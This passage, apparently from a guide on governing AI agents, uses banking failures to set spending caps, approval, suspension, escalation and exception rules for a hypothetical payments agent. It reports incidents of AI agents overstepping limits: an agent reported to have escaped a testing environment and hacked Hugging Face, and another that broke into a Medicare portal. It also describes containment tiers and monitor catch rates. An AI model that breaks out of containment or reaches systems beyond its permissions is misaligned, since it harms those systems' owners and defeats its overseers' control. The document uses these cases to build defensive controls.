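Separation fails if the test system holds a password for the live one, and it can also fail if test data gets into the live system. In October 2011, ten months before its disaster, Knight ran a weekend test of its recovery plans using test data. On Monday morning one of its trading desks was still using that data to generate automated prices, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that particular problem but did not ask whether it had adequate protection against erroneous orders in general.

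Tests can also miss faults in how systems work together, even when each system works correctly on its own. Citigroup tested its systems one at a time and did not follow a trade through all of them. The PRA thought that doing so could have exposed gaps in its controls. The invented company should send an excessive test payment from the agent to an imitation bank account and check that something blocks it on the way.

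The most capable agents may also need stronger barriers than ordinary test systems provide. The Express Tribune reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A company testing an agent's ability to attack computer systems should therefore assume that the agent may also attack the barriers containing it.

### Approval of irreversible actions

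In its final guidance, the FSB tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval. In its June draft, it had suggested that one or two people approve transactions above a certain value. Approval works best for actions that are rare, hard to reverse and easy for a person to judge. For example, a clerk who phones a supplier to confirm new bank details can stop a fraud that no spending cap would detect.

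Requiring approval for every action takes a lot of staff time. If a clerk needs three minutes to check an invoice, checking 1,000 invoices a day takes 50 hours, which is more than six full-time clerks can do. If approval is needed only for invoices that are large or where the supplier's details have changed, and there are 40 of these a day, the checks take two hours.

People may also stop checking carefully when they get too many requests, though most measurements of this come from outside AI. In a 2006 review of research on prescribing software, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were probably irrelevant to the patient, so the high override rate does not prove carelessness. Ancker and colleagues (2017) came closer to measuring fatigue when they found that primary care clinicians became 30% less likely to accept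 a reminder with each additional reminder they received during a visit. The effect is large, although the study was observational and visits with many reminders may have involved more complicated patients.

Reviewers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff search bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Errors should be even rarer among the payments agent's invoices, at most 0.1%. Searching an image differs from comparing an invoice with an order, so the study's percentages may not apply to invoice review. Still, a company should expect its reviewers to become less alert as its agent improves.

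There is less evidence about people who approve agents' actions. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the permission requests they received. They may have done so out of fatigue, or because the agent mostly asked to do sensible things. The Citigroup trader who overrode hundreds of warnings in moments is a clearer example of a person not reviewing what they approved, though this is only one case.

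The FSB recommends investigating reviewers who always approve an agent's suggestions. A company can learn more by adding known errors to the queue and blocking those payments in case a reviewer approves them. If a reviewer catches 35 of 50 planted errors, the true detection rate is probably between 56% and 81%. To be cautious, the company could then assume that approval stops roughly half of such errors and set its other limits accordingly. Reviewers would also see errors more often, which may keep them more alert. The FSB wants performance measures to reward the quality of these decisions, so a clerk who catches errors should not score worse than a colleague who approves more invoices.

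The approval request should also show the clerk the most serious warning at the top, such as "bank details changed yesterday", instead of a list of hundreds of warnings. If nobody responds, the software should refuse the payment. If it pays automatically when a timer runs out, a payment can go through just because the reviewer was distracted.

### Suspension

Suspension is for problems that the other controls failed to prevent. The FSB describes kill switches that range from a complete shutdown to a gradual return to human operation. For the payments agent, an intermediate setting might let it match invoices to orders and prepare payments, but not send them. Staff are more likely to use a switch that leaves some of the agent's tasks running, because a false alarm then disrupts less work.

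A complete shutdown leaves clerks paying the most urgent invoices by hand while the rest wait. Stopping a coding agent halfway through a change to a database could also leave the data inconsistent. Engineers can reduce this risk by dividing the work into steps that either finish completely or have no effect.

Suspension often fails because it covers too little. If an engineer turns off an agent's model, payments the agent has already queued at the bank may still go out, and other agents it started may keep working. A proper stop disables the agent's login, cancels its waiting payments and halts every agent working on its behalf. The stop must also work without the agent's cooperation, so a message asking the agent to stop is not enough.

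Some suspensions should be automatic. The FSB notes that people cannot practically monitor agents' decisions in real time as the use of agents grows. The company could suspend the payments agent if it tries to exceed its cap three times in an hour, or if it pays five new bank accounts in ten minutes. These triggers will sometimes stop an agent that is working properly, and a person should decide when to restart it.

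The company should also practise stopping the agent. Suppose clerks check its payments every hour, and in a drill they take another 15 minutes to find someone with the right login to halt it. The stop time is then 75 minutes instead of 60, and the hourly cap must fall from $500,000 to $400,000 to keep losses within $500,000. Giving the clerks on duty their own off switch would probably be cheaper than paying the invoices above the lower cap by hand.

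## Detecting breaches and escalating them

Even with hard limits, the hypothetical company should expect breaches, because software cannot enforce every limit and conditions change. The company needs to settle beforehand who will hear about a breach, how soon, and what happens to the agent while they decide how to respond.

### Actions and changed conditions

Some breaches result from an action. For example, an agent that answers customers' questions might open 60 customer records in an hour when its limit is 50.

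An agent can also breach a limit without doing anything unusual. Suppose the board does not allow any agent to both change a supplier's bank details and pay that supplier, but a vendor's update to the company's payments software automatically gives the payments agent a tool for editing bank details. The company should count a breach from the moment the agent gets the tool, because a fraudster's email could cause the agent to use it at any time. A new model can have the same effect without any new tools. After a model upgrade, an agent that could previously only fill in a search form might write database queries that return records nobody meant it to see.

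The payments agent's cap of $125,000 an hour assumes that clerks check its work every four hours. If the clerk who does the midday check is ill and nobody covers, an error could continue for eight hours and cost $1 million. That is twice what the board accepts from one event, yet the agent would never have exceeded its cap. The company can catch this by treating a missed check as a breach.

The record of an agent's actions will show that it opened 60 customer records, but not that it has a new tool. To find the tool, someone has to compare the agent's permissions, model and supervision with its inventory entry, preferably every day. The tool may not have caused any harm by then, but other agents have probably received the update that added it, so staff should check them too.

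If the software blocks a payment above the agent's cap, there is no breach. The company should still record the attempt, because an agent that suddenly starts requesting such payments may have another fault.

### From detection to the record

Suppose the payments agent's model changes overnight, and the new version misreads the account number on one format of invoice. The agent starts work at 8:00. At 10:40 a clerk notices that the agent has sent six payments, totalling $24,000, to the wrong account. The company then has to contain the fault, classify it, notify people, decide what to do, remedy the harm and record what happened.

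To contain the fault, the clerk suspends the agent's permission to send money and cancels any payments still pending at the bank, without waiting for a manager's approval.

The clerk or a colleague in the risk team then classifies the breach by cause and size. The size should be the most the fault could have cost, which may be far more than the losses found so far. Under the hourly cap, the agent could have sent up to $375,000 to wrong accounts since 8:00, so the company should treat the breach as that size until someone has checked the rest of the morning's payments.

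Staff should send the payments manager and the chief risk officer the same message at the same time, so that neither depends on the other to pass it on. Staff should also tell the bank immediately, because a payment becomes harder to recall as time passes. The first message can be incomplete, but it needs to cover what happened, what staff have stopped, what they don't yet know, and when they will send an update.

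Someone with authority then decides whether the agent may restart and on what conditions, such as going back to the old model. Staff recover what money they can, pay the right suppliers and retest the agent. They also record each decision, the reasons for it and the time of each step. Auditors can later use this record to check whether the agent was stopped within the four hours used to set the cap.

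Under the FSB's 2013 principles, the head of a business and the chief risk officer both have to report breaches and act on them. They should also act when an exposure is approaching its limit, and warning thresholds are meant to prompt this. The chief executive sets the policy for telling the board and the supervisor about serious breaches. The board discusses breaches and makes sure management has taken appropriate action.

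The FSB sets no deadlines and asks people only to be "prompt" or "timely". A company that adopts these duties should set deadlines in hours or days, because executives may otherwise think it is prompt to discuss a breach at next month's meeting.

### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion when one client, Archegos Capital Management, collapsed in March 2021, even though the bank had limits, daily monitoring, an independent risk function and a committee for its riskiest clients. Archegos invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. It used swaps, contracts that let a client gain from rising share prices while depositing only a fraction of the shares' value, called margin, with the bank. If the shares fell and Archegos could not pay, the bank would bear any loss beyond the margin.

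The fullest account is Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which draws on more than 80 interviews by the law firm Paul, Weiss and its advisers. A committee of the bank's directors oversaw the investigation, so the report is probably more reliable on what staff and managers did than on the board's part in the loss.

In 2019 the bank agreed to cut the margin on Archegos's swaps from an average of 20% to 7.5%. Archegos then bought many more swaps, and the bank's exposure soon far exceeded its limits:

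| Date | Measure | Exposure | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure if Archegos defaulted, at 95% confidence | More than $200 million | $20 million |
| 22 July 2020 | Loss in a severe market crash | $828 million | $250 million |
| August 2020 | Potential exposure | Just under $530 million | $20 million |
| 1 September 2020 | Loss in a milder scenario, "Bad Week" | Nearly $500 million | $250 million |

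Archegos was over its limit on potential exposure for much of 2020, and over its scenario limit almost every week from late July until it defaulted the following March. Its exposure grew partly through new trades and partly because the shares it already held rose in price. The bank could have demanded more margin in either case, because its contract let it change the amount.

Many people at the bank knew about the breaches. The analyst responsible for Archegos told his supervisor that the risk unit inside the business was understaffed. In September 2020 a new committee, which the bank had created after losing $214 million on another hedge fund, discussed Archegos. The investment bank's chief risk officer and chief operating officer co-chaired it. The committee told the credit risk team to report any changes and agreed to return to Archegos "at a future meeting", but set no deadline for ending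 the breaches. It did not discuss Archegos again for nearly six months.

At its next discussion, on 8 March 2021, the committee decided to move Archegos to stricter margin rules within a couple of weeks. Without progress by the middle of the following week, the bank would ask for another $250 million. Engineers had already calculated that the rules the bank applied to Archegos's other trades would require an extra $3 billion. Paul, Weiss found no evidence that the head of the business's risk unit had passed this figure to the independent risk function. Between 11 and 19 March, the bank paid Archegos $2.4 billion in margin that it owed because the shares Archegos had bet on had risen.

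The investment bank's chief executive and the group's chief risk officer both recalled first hearing about Archegos on 24 March, two days before it defaulted. According to Fortune (2021), the group's chief executive, Thomas Gottstein, told reporters, "Archegos was discussed, but it was not escalated."

Escalation achieved little partly because the people responsible for it had reasons to be patient. The head of the business's risk unit had previously covered Archegos in a sales role, and the business feared that a large margin demand would drive the client away. Staff also discounted the potential exposure figures because the bank had changed the calculation in January 2020, although their distrust was a good reason to fix the calculation quickly. When the crash scenario also showed a breach, the business persuaded the risk function to use the milder scenario.

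British credit risk staff had noted drawbacks to temporarily raising the risk limit for Archegos, but the PRA found that the senior risk managers who approved the increase never received those comments. The PRA later fined two of the bank's British companies £87 million.

Telling more senior people sooner might not have prevented the loss. The committee already included several senior executives, and they accepted assurances that the business was dealing with the problem. An automatic consequence would probably have worked better, such as a ban on new swaps until Archegos was back under its limits. According to the PRA, the bank's unused options included refusing further large transactions. Credit Suisse's investigators concluded that people had failed to act on risks the bank's systems had identified.

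### Containment before a meeting

Archegos's exposure grew over months, so even a monthly committee had time to act. An agent may allow less time. If the invented company took two hours to get the payments manager, the chief risk officer and an engineer on a call, the payments agent could send another $250,000 to the wrong accounts in that time without exceeding its cap. Software or the clerk on duty therefore has to contain the agent before the executives decide whether to restart it.

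Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, a framework developed in the risk department of the bank Barclays, propose four levels of containment:

| Level | What happens to the agent |
|---|---|
| Monitor | It keeps working, while software collects more information and a person reviews high-risk decisions |
| Stop new plans | It finishes its current task but cannot start a new plan or change its goal until a person has reviewed it |
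| Restrict | It loses some tools, or can use them only to read information |
| Isolate | It runs in a separate environment, where its tools return realistic responses but have no effect outside |

How strongly to respond depends on the violation and on how risky the agent is. In one example, software monitors a trading agent more closely when its behaviour is more than two standard deviations from its usual strategy. The software restricts the agent if it tries to trade something it isn't permitted to, and isolates it if its position exceeds 150% of the limit. The 150% threshold would make little sense for a hard limit, which should have blocked the trade at 100%. These numbers are illustrative, and a company would have to choose its own.

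Wang and colleagues favour gradual responses because a sudden stop can cause harm, for instance if a trading agent has completed only one of two linked trades. Isolation lets engineers watch a faulty agent without endangering anyone. But if an isolated payments agent marks simulated payments as complete in the real accounts, suppliers will go unpaid and nobody will notice until they complain.

In tests on 1,033 synthetic scenarios, MI9 detected 99.8% of violations, compared with 94.0% and 68.5% for two combinations of existing monitoring tools. However, it stopped only 57.8% of attempted violations before they were complete, compared with 11.6% and 2.0% for the other tools. Language models wrote the scenarios, produced the monitoring logs and scored the results, so the tests are weak evidence of how MI9 would perform with real agents. Still, the results are a useful warning that a system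 can detect almost every violation but fail to stop many of them in time.

The framework's rules for sequences of actions also accept some missed violations to avoid halting legitimate work, which Wang and colleagues consider the worse mistake in many cases. For the payments agent, missing a violation is probably worse. Suppose each false alarm costs $500 in clerks' time, and each justified halt prevents one hour of wrong payments, worth $125,000. Halting the agent is then worthwhile if more than one alarm in 250 is justified. The calculation would be very different for an agent that monitors hospital patients, because turning it off could be dangerous.

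### The Medicare breach and reporting deadlines

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it accessed patients' records or other personal information. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "completely unacceptable" but its direct implications "minor", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

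OpenAI did not tell the Australian government about the breach until 10 September, 83 days after it happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces much of the delay using documents that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of agent runs. At least 29 more days passed before OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and began dealing with the email about 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

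OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face incident in July led it to review its agents' earlier activity. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation before sending the agencies a detailed account, and later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A short, incomplete message in August would have let Services Australia start looking for the vulnerability about four weeks earlier. It would also have needed to go to a named person or a duty desk, since even a prompt report can go unread in a public inbox.

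Two American states have set reporting deadlines for developers of the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. The 72-hour deadline will probably produce more incomplete or wrong reports than the 15-day one, but officials will have them while there may still be time to limit the harm.

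A 15-day deadline counted from 12 August would have expired on 27 August, and a 72-hour one on 15 August. Both dates are well before OpenAI's email, but neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the incident. California's law might not have covered the Medicare breach, because its definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. Reports under the law also go to state officials, not to the organisation whose systems an agent has entered.

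Australia plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. The government has accepted a review's recommendation to consider fixed reporting times but has not yet set any, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

The invented company does not develop AI models, so the two American laws would not apply to it, but other deadlines might. For instance, if its agents exposed the personal data of people in the European Union, it would generally have 72 hours to tell the data protection authority. Its lawyers should work out in advance which rules would apply to a breach.

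### An escalation table

The company could use a table that lists a warning threshold, a limit, a named person and a deadline. At the warning threshold, the agent keeps working while someone reviews it. At the limit, the agent loses the relevant permission, and the named person has until the deadline to decide what happens next.

| What the company measures | Warning threshold | Limit | Immediate response at the limit | Who decides, and by when |
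|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment requests blocked by the hourly cap | 1 in an hour | 3 in an hour | Software suspends the agent's payments | Payments manager, within 1 hour |
| Possible wrong payments with one cause | $25,000 | $125,000 | Clerk suspends payments and cancels those waiting | Chief risk officer, within 2 hours; chief executive the same day if the total could exceed $500,000 |
| Ordering system down after an agent's change | 15 minutes | 1 hour | Software blocks further releases and restores the previous version | Manager of the coding team, within 15 minutes |
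| Customers whose records agents have exposed this year | 1 | 50 | Software removes the agents' access to customer records | Chief risk officer, within 4 hours |
| Permissions missing from the agent's inventory entry | None | 1 | Software removes the permission | Agent owner, within 1 working day |
| Losses from all agents this year | $1.2 million | $1.7 million | Software halts the introduction of new agents | Board, within 5 working days |

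The limits on losses, lost orders and exposed records are below the board's tolerances, so people have time to act before the company exceeds one. In the example of the misread invoices, the possible loss of $375,000 would be escalated to the chief risk officer, who would have until 12:40 to decide. If the clerk had reported only the $24,000 found so far, that amount would not have reached the warning threshold.

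If the named person misses the deadline, the agent stays suspended and the decision passes to the next most senior person. Each decision-maker therefore needs a deputy, or clerks could spend all day paying invoices by hand while one executive is on a long flight. Keeping the agent suspended makes delay inconvenient for the department that wants it back, whereas at Credit Suisse the business could keep trading with Archegos while the discussions continued.

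The table has no warning for payments approaching the hourly cap because the agent has enough invoices to spend four times the cap, so it will work close to the cap all day. A warning at $100,000 would go off every hour, and staff would soon stop reading it, much as Knight's staff ignored the 97 error emails before the market opened.

Even a fairly accurate alarm can produce too many alerts when errors are rare. Suppose software checks the company's 1,000 daily payments, of which 0.8 are wrong on average. It flags 90% of the wrong payments and 2% of the correct ones. Staff will receive about 21 alerts a day, and only one in 29 will be justified. Investigating the day's alerts at ten minutes each will take three and a half hours.

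A stricter alarm might flag only 70% of the wrong payments and 0.2% of the correct ones. Staff would then get fewer than three alerts a day, and about one in five would be for a wrong payment. Staff could still find more errors with this alarm, even though it flags fewer of them. If they properly investigate only half of the looser alarm's 21 alerts, they will find about 45% of the wrong payments, compared with 70% if they properly investigate every alert from the stricter one. The company could plant errors to test which alarm works better.

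The company should combine alerts that have the same cause. If 40 coding agents receive the same faulty instruction, 40 separate alerts would make the problem harder to understand and might hide an unrelated one. If a breach is still there a week later, the company should send it to someone more senior instead of just listing it again. Credit Suisse's staff meant breaches of the potential exposure limit to be rare and serious, yet Archegos appeared on their lists of offenders for much of 2020.

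## Approving exceptions and changing limits

Whoever decides how to respond to a breach can end it in four ways. Suppose an agent that answers customers' questions keeps opening 60 records an hour when its limit is 50. The company could slow the agent down to 50. It could grant an exception (approved, time-limited permission to exceed a limit) that lets the agent open 60 an hour until Friday. It could raise the limit to 60 permanently. Or it could change the measure, for instance by excluding records that contain only a name, which might lower the count to 45.

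Only slowing the agent down makes the customers' data safer. An exception, a higher limit or a new measure also removes the breach from the list, but the agent still opens the same 60 records. Any of these can be the right decision, because a busy week may justify an exception, the limit may be too low, and some measures are faulty. But a board that sees only the number of open breaches can't tell whether a breach was closed by reducing the risk or by approving an exception or changing the limit or measure.

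### JPMorgan's new value-at-risk model

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase ended a breach of a risk limit by raising the limit and then changing how it measured the risk, while the risk itself grew. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits the bank had not lent out, also traded credit derivatives, whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. One of its London traders took such large positions that competitors called him the London Whale. The fullest public account is *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

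One of the office's main limits was on value-at-risk, which JPMorgan calculated for one day at 95% confidence. The $95 million limit therefore meant that the office should expect to lose more than that on at most about one trading day in 20.

In January 2012 the office exceeded its own limit, and its trades pushed the whole bank over the bank-wide limit of $125 million for four days in a row. The bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and its chief risk officer approved a temporary increase to $140 million until the end of the month. On paper this was a good exception, because people outside the trading office approved it and it had a stated reason and an expiry date. But the request also mentioned that the office would soon have a new model, so the approvers could expect the breach to end even if nobody sold anything.

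The new model took effect in late January and cut the office's value-at-risk overnight from $132 million, well over the $95 million limit, to $66 million. The portfolio's face value grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later.

An employee of the investment office had developed the model, and staff ran it by copying figures between spreadsheets by hand. According to JPMorgan's *Management Task Force* report (2013), one formula divided by the sum of two numbers when the developer had meant to divide by their average. This error probably halved the volatility used in the calculation. The bank withdrew the model in May and went back to the old one.

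Other measures had continued to show the danger. The portfolio exceeded a limit on its sensitivity to credit prices by 100% in January and by more than 1,000% in mid-April. The subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the portfolio's limits and advisory thresholds in four months, and found that the bank mostly ignored them or ended them by raising the limit. In February another of the bank's models estimated a possible loss of $6.3 billion over a year. A senior risk manager in the office dismissed that estimate as "garbage", but the bank lost at least $6.2 billion.

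JPMorgan had reasons to replace the old model, which staff thought overstated the risk. Even a correct new model might not have prevented the loss, because the traders were already exceeding other limits with few consequences. But the bank would have found it harder to overlook a value-at-risk that stayed above its limit all spring.

### Silicon Valley Bank's deposit assumptions

Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as technology companies deposited the money they had raised from investors. It put much of this money into long-dated securities, which lose value when interest rates rise. According to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the bank's failure, the bank exceeded its limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off from 2017. In April 2022 it dealt with the breach by changing its assumptions about how long customers would keep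 their deposits there. Over the same period it removed hedges against rising rates.

The limits applied to the economic value of equity, which is the present value of what the bank owns minus the present value of what it owes. This measure depends heavily on how long the bank assumes its deposits will last, as a hypothetical example shows. If a bank owns $100 billion of bonds with a duration of six years, a rise of one percentage point in interest rates lowers their value by about $6 billion. The rise also lowers the present value of what the bank owes its depositors, which offsets part of the loss. If the bank has $90 billion of deposits and assumes they have a duration of two years, the offset is about $1.8 billion and the net loss is $4.2 billion. If it assumes four years, the offset is $3.6 billion and the net loss is $2.4 billion. Changing the assumption reduces the measured risk by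 more than 40%, even though the bank's bonds and deposits are the same.

It was odd to assume that deposits would last longer when interest rates were rising, because customers could earn more elsewhere. The Federal Reserve called the assumptions "counterintuitive".

The bank's board had little chance of noticing. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the same review, reports that the board's risk appetite statement did not include the economic value of equity. The statement covered only how a gradual one-percentage-point fall in rates would affect one year's interest income, so it did not test the rise in rates that harmed the bank. The board's risk committee heard about the breaches, but the reviewers found no evidence that the full board did. They also found no sign that anyone had reviewed the interest-rate limits since at least 2018, and the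 bank's policy did not specify what to report when a breach lasted a long time. The Federal Reserve had noted the breach in an internal report for late 2021, according to its *Additional Topics* chapter.

Later in 2022 the bank also changed its liquidity stress test, which estimated whether it could pay customers who withdrew money in a crisis. At the end of August the test showed a 30-day shortfall of roughly $18 billion. In October managers changed two assumptions, which reduced the cash the test required by about $13 billion. The bank was also borrowing more and trying to arrange other funding, and Federal Reserve reviewers could not establish what the managers intended. But the reviewers concluded that changing a model's assumptions is not an appropriate way to get back within a limit.

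On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities it had sold. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the morning after that. Customers had good reason to hurry, because about 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* chapter. The bank might have failed even if it had stayed within its interest-rate limits, because few banks could survive a run that fast, but staying within them would have reduced the losses that alarmed its customers.

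### Rules for granting an exception

The invented company's payments manager benefits from a higher cap, because the department then pays fewer invoices by hand. Someone outside the department should therefore approve any exception. The chief risk officer could approve an exception if its worst case stays within the board's tolerance, but only the board should be able to approve one that would exceed it.

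Outside approval is a weak safeguard by itself, as JPMorgan's temporary increase shows. At Credit Suisse, too, the managers who raised Archegos's limit never received their staff's comments on the drawbacks. The request should include any objections from the people who check the agent's work, in their own words.

Each exception also needs an expiry date, and software should automatically restore the old limit on that date. Renewing an exception every quarter effectively raises the limit without anyone properly considering the change, so the company could allow one renewal and then require the department to manage within the limit or ask for a permanent change.

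The written reason should include the work that would otherwise go undone, the alternatives the department tried, and the largest loss the exception could lead to, with the calculation. A reason such as "business need" is too vague for an auditor to assess a year later.

The board should regularly see how many exceptions are open, how old they are and how many are renewals. It should also see how much extra loss the open exceptions make possible, because a manager could keep the count low by asking for one broad exception instead of five narrow ones. This total should group exceptions for agents that share a model, because one bad update to the model could cause the extra losses allowed under all of them at once.

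### Rules for changing a limit or a measure

A permanent change to a limit should go back to whoever approved the original, with the calculation that produced it. If the payments agent's cap came from a stop time of four hours, a shorter stop time is a good reason to raise it, and four months without an accident is a poor one. (AI laboratories that revise their own safety commitments face a similar question about what should justify the change.)

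Changes to how a risk is measured are harder to judge than changes to the limit itself because they look technical. The best protection is to run the old and new measures side by side for perhaps three months, and to keep enforcing the limit on the old measure until someone outside the team has explained why the results differ.

Say the payments team proposes to stop counting duplicate payments that suppliers return within a week. Among 20,000 payments, there are 26 errors under the old measure, a rate of 0.13%, and 14 under the new one, a rate of 0.07%. The limit is 0.1%, so the change would end a breach. An analyst who saw only the new rate would think the agent had improved. With both rates, a risk analyst can check that the 12 excluded errors are all returned duplicates. The board's statement covers losses before recoveries, so the company should reject the change.

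Even if the new measure is better, the company may need to change the limit. If the new measure halves every reading and the limit stays the same, the agent can take about twice as much risk as before. The chief risk officer should work out what the new measure would have shown at the highest level of risk the company previously accepted, and use that reading as the starting point for the new limit.

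The company should also back-test its measures by comparing their predictions with what later happens. A bank's losses should exceed its one-day, 95% value-at-risk on about 12 or 13 of 250 trading days. If they do so on 30, the model probably underestimates risk. Silicon Valley Bank did not back-test its interest-rate models, according to the Federal Reserve. A company can back-test an agent's estimated error rate against the errors that suppliers later report, though some suppliers will not report being paid twice.

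### A request to double the hourly cap

The payments team asks to raise the agent's cap from $125,000 to $250,000 in any 60 minutes for the last three working days of December. The number of invoices doubles at that time of year, and suppliers complain when payments slip into January.

With the current stop time of four hours, the agent could send $1 million to the wrong accounts before anyone stopped it, twice what the board accepts from one event. The chief risk officer therefore can't approve the request as it stands. Checks are also most likely to run late at year-end, when the clerks are busy.

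The team then offers to check the payments every 90 minutes instead of every four hours. Comparing each batch with the supplier records takes 20 minutes, and the clerks can switch the agent off themselves, so the stop time would be at most 110 minutes. Any 110 minutes fit inside two 60-minute periods, so the agent could send at most twice the hourly cap, or $500,000. This leaves nothing for bank fees or the cost of an investigation, which also count towards the event. The chief risk officer reduces the new cap to $225,000, which leaves $50,000 for these costs.

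The extra $100,000 an hour lets the agent pay about 600 more average invoices over the three days. At five minutes each, clerks would need 50 hours to pay these by hand, whereas the extra checks take about four. The ordinary errors hardly matter, since 0.1% of another $2.4 million is only $2,400. The approval might read:

> From 8 a.m. on 29 December to 4 p.m. on 31 December 2026, the payments agent may send up to $225,000 in any 60 minutes instead of $125,000. Without this exception, about 600 invoices would be late or need paying by hand. Two named clerks, who have no other year-end work, will check all payments every 90 minutes. If a check is not complete 20 minutes after it is due, software will pause the agent until someone finishes the check. The largest loss from one fault is $450,000 before fees. The payments manager requested the exception and the chief risk officer approved it.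 It ends automatically and does not change the permanent cap.

The calculation also suggests that the permanent arrangement is a poor one. If four more checks a day let the agent safely pay nearly twice as much, the company should consider making them all year. That would change the limit, and the chief risk officer should review the change in January, when there is no queue of unpaid invoices to rush the decision.

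### Widening an agent's autonomy

An exception ends on a set date, but an agent that earns more autonomy keeps it until something changes. The company might start by having a clerk approve each of the agent's payments before it goes out. If the agent does well, clerks could check payments afterwards, and later check only the unusual ones. Each step should depend on a record of the agent's work, not on how long it has been running.

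If checkers found every error, a record of about 3,000 consecutive correct payments would be reasonable evidence of an error rate below 0.1%. But checkers will miss some errors, so the company needs a longer record. If clerks catch 70% of the errors that the company plants in their queue, they probably miss some of the agent's errors too, and the company needs about 4,300 payments without a detected error to draw the same conclusion. The record should also include hard cases, such as new suppliers and year-end volumes, because good results in quiet weeks don't show that the agent can manage busy ones.

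An agent's good work at one task is little evidence of how it will do at another. Thousands of correct payments would not justify letting the agent change suppliers' bank details, because it has never done so, and the board forbids combining the two anyway. The company would also do better to widen autonomy and access at different times. If it removes a clerk's approval and adds a new tool in the same week, it will struggle to tell which change caused any new errors. The spending cap should stay in place throughout, to limit losses from failures too rare to show up in the record.

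Changes to the agent make some or all of its record out of date:

| What changed | What the company does |
|---|---|
| The model, including an update by its supplier | Restores the clerk's approval until the new version passes a comparison with the old one |
| The agent's instructions | Runs the same comparison before the new instructions go live |
| A new tool or permission | Requires approval for every use of it, and repeats the comparison for the agent's existing work |
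| A new kind of work, such as invoices in foreign currencies | Requires approval for that work until the agent has a separate record on it |

If the company started again from nothing after every update, checking 3,000 payments at three minutes each would take 150 hours. It can save most of this time by running both versions on the same 3,000 past invoices, without sending any money, and checking only the invoices on which they disagree. If they disagree on 60, the checks take three hours. This misses errors that both versions make, but the old version's record already gives a limit on how common those are. The method also depends on the supplier keeping the old version available and on next month's invoices resembling last month's.

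Reducing an agent's autonomy should be much easier than widening it. The clerk on duty should be able to reduce it immediately, and an attempt at a forbidden action, a missed check, or an unannounced model update should reduce it automatically.

The company also needs a trigger for responding to a gradual decline in the agent's accuracy. At full speed, the agent makes 5,000 payments a week, so an error rate of 0.1% would produce five wrong payments in an average week. If errors are independent, ten or more would occur by chance in about one week in 31. If the error rate tripled, ten or more would occur in 93% of weeks. Ten wrong payments in a week is therefore a sensible trigger for bringing back the clerk's approval if staff find nearly all the errors, but the trigger should be lower if they find only 70%.

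### Error budgets

Software engineers similarly link permission for new risks to past failures. Google's engineers describe the method in *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), edited by Betsy Beyer and colleagues. They set a target for a service, for example that 99.9% of requests should succeed. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, so a service that receives a million requests in four weeks may fail 1,000 of them. Developers can release new features while some of the budget is left. In the sample policy in Google's *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018), a team that has used up its budget for the past four weeks halts all changes except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back on target.

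The arrangement gives developers a reason to care about failures, because failures automatically delay their own releases. Google's engineers attribute about 70% of outages to changes in a live system, so pausing changes works well for them.

The hypothetical company could treat its $1 million yearly limit on the payments agent's ordinary errors as a budget of $250,000 over any 13 weeks. Once wrong payments reached that amount, the team could not add tools or widen the agent's autonomy until the 13-week total fell back below it. A rolling period is better than calendar quarters, which would reset the total every three months even if the agent was still faulty.

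Pausing changes may do less for agents than for ordinary software. A new invoice format or a supplier's update can make the agent worse even when the company has changed nothing, and an agent that is already making mistakes will keep making them during a pause. When the budget runs out, the company should therefore also reduce the agent's autonomy. Budgets suit only harms that the company accepts in small amounts. Nobody should treat the 200 customers' records in the board's statement as an allowance to use up for faster releases, and the forbidden actions should have no budget.

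### Staff who go around the limits

Some managers will object that strict limits push staff towards tools the company hasn't approved. If an employee pastes customers' letters into a chatbot through a personal account, the company can't limit, record or stop that use, so a strict limit could leave it worse off than a loose one. In Microsoft and LinkedIn's *2024 Work Trend Index*, a survey of 31,000 people, 78% of those who used AI at work said they brought their own tools. The survey doesn't show that limits were the cause, since many employers offered no approved tool at the time. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the finding, because it sells AI tools to employers.

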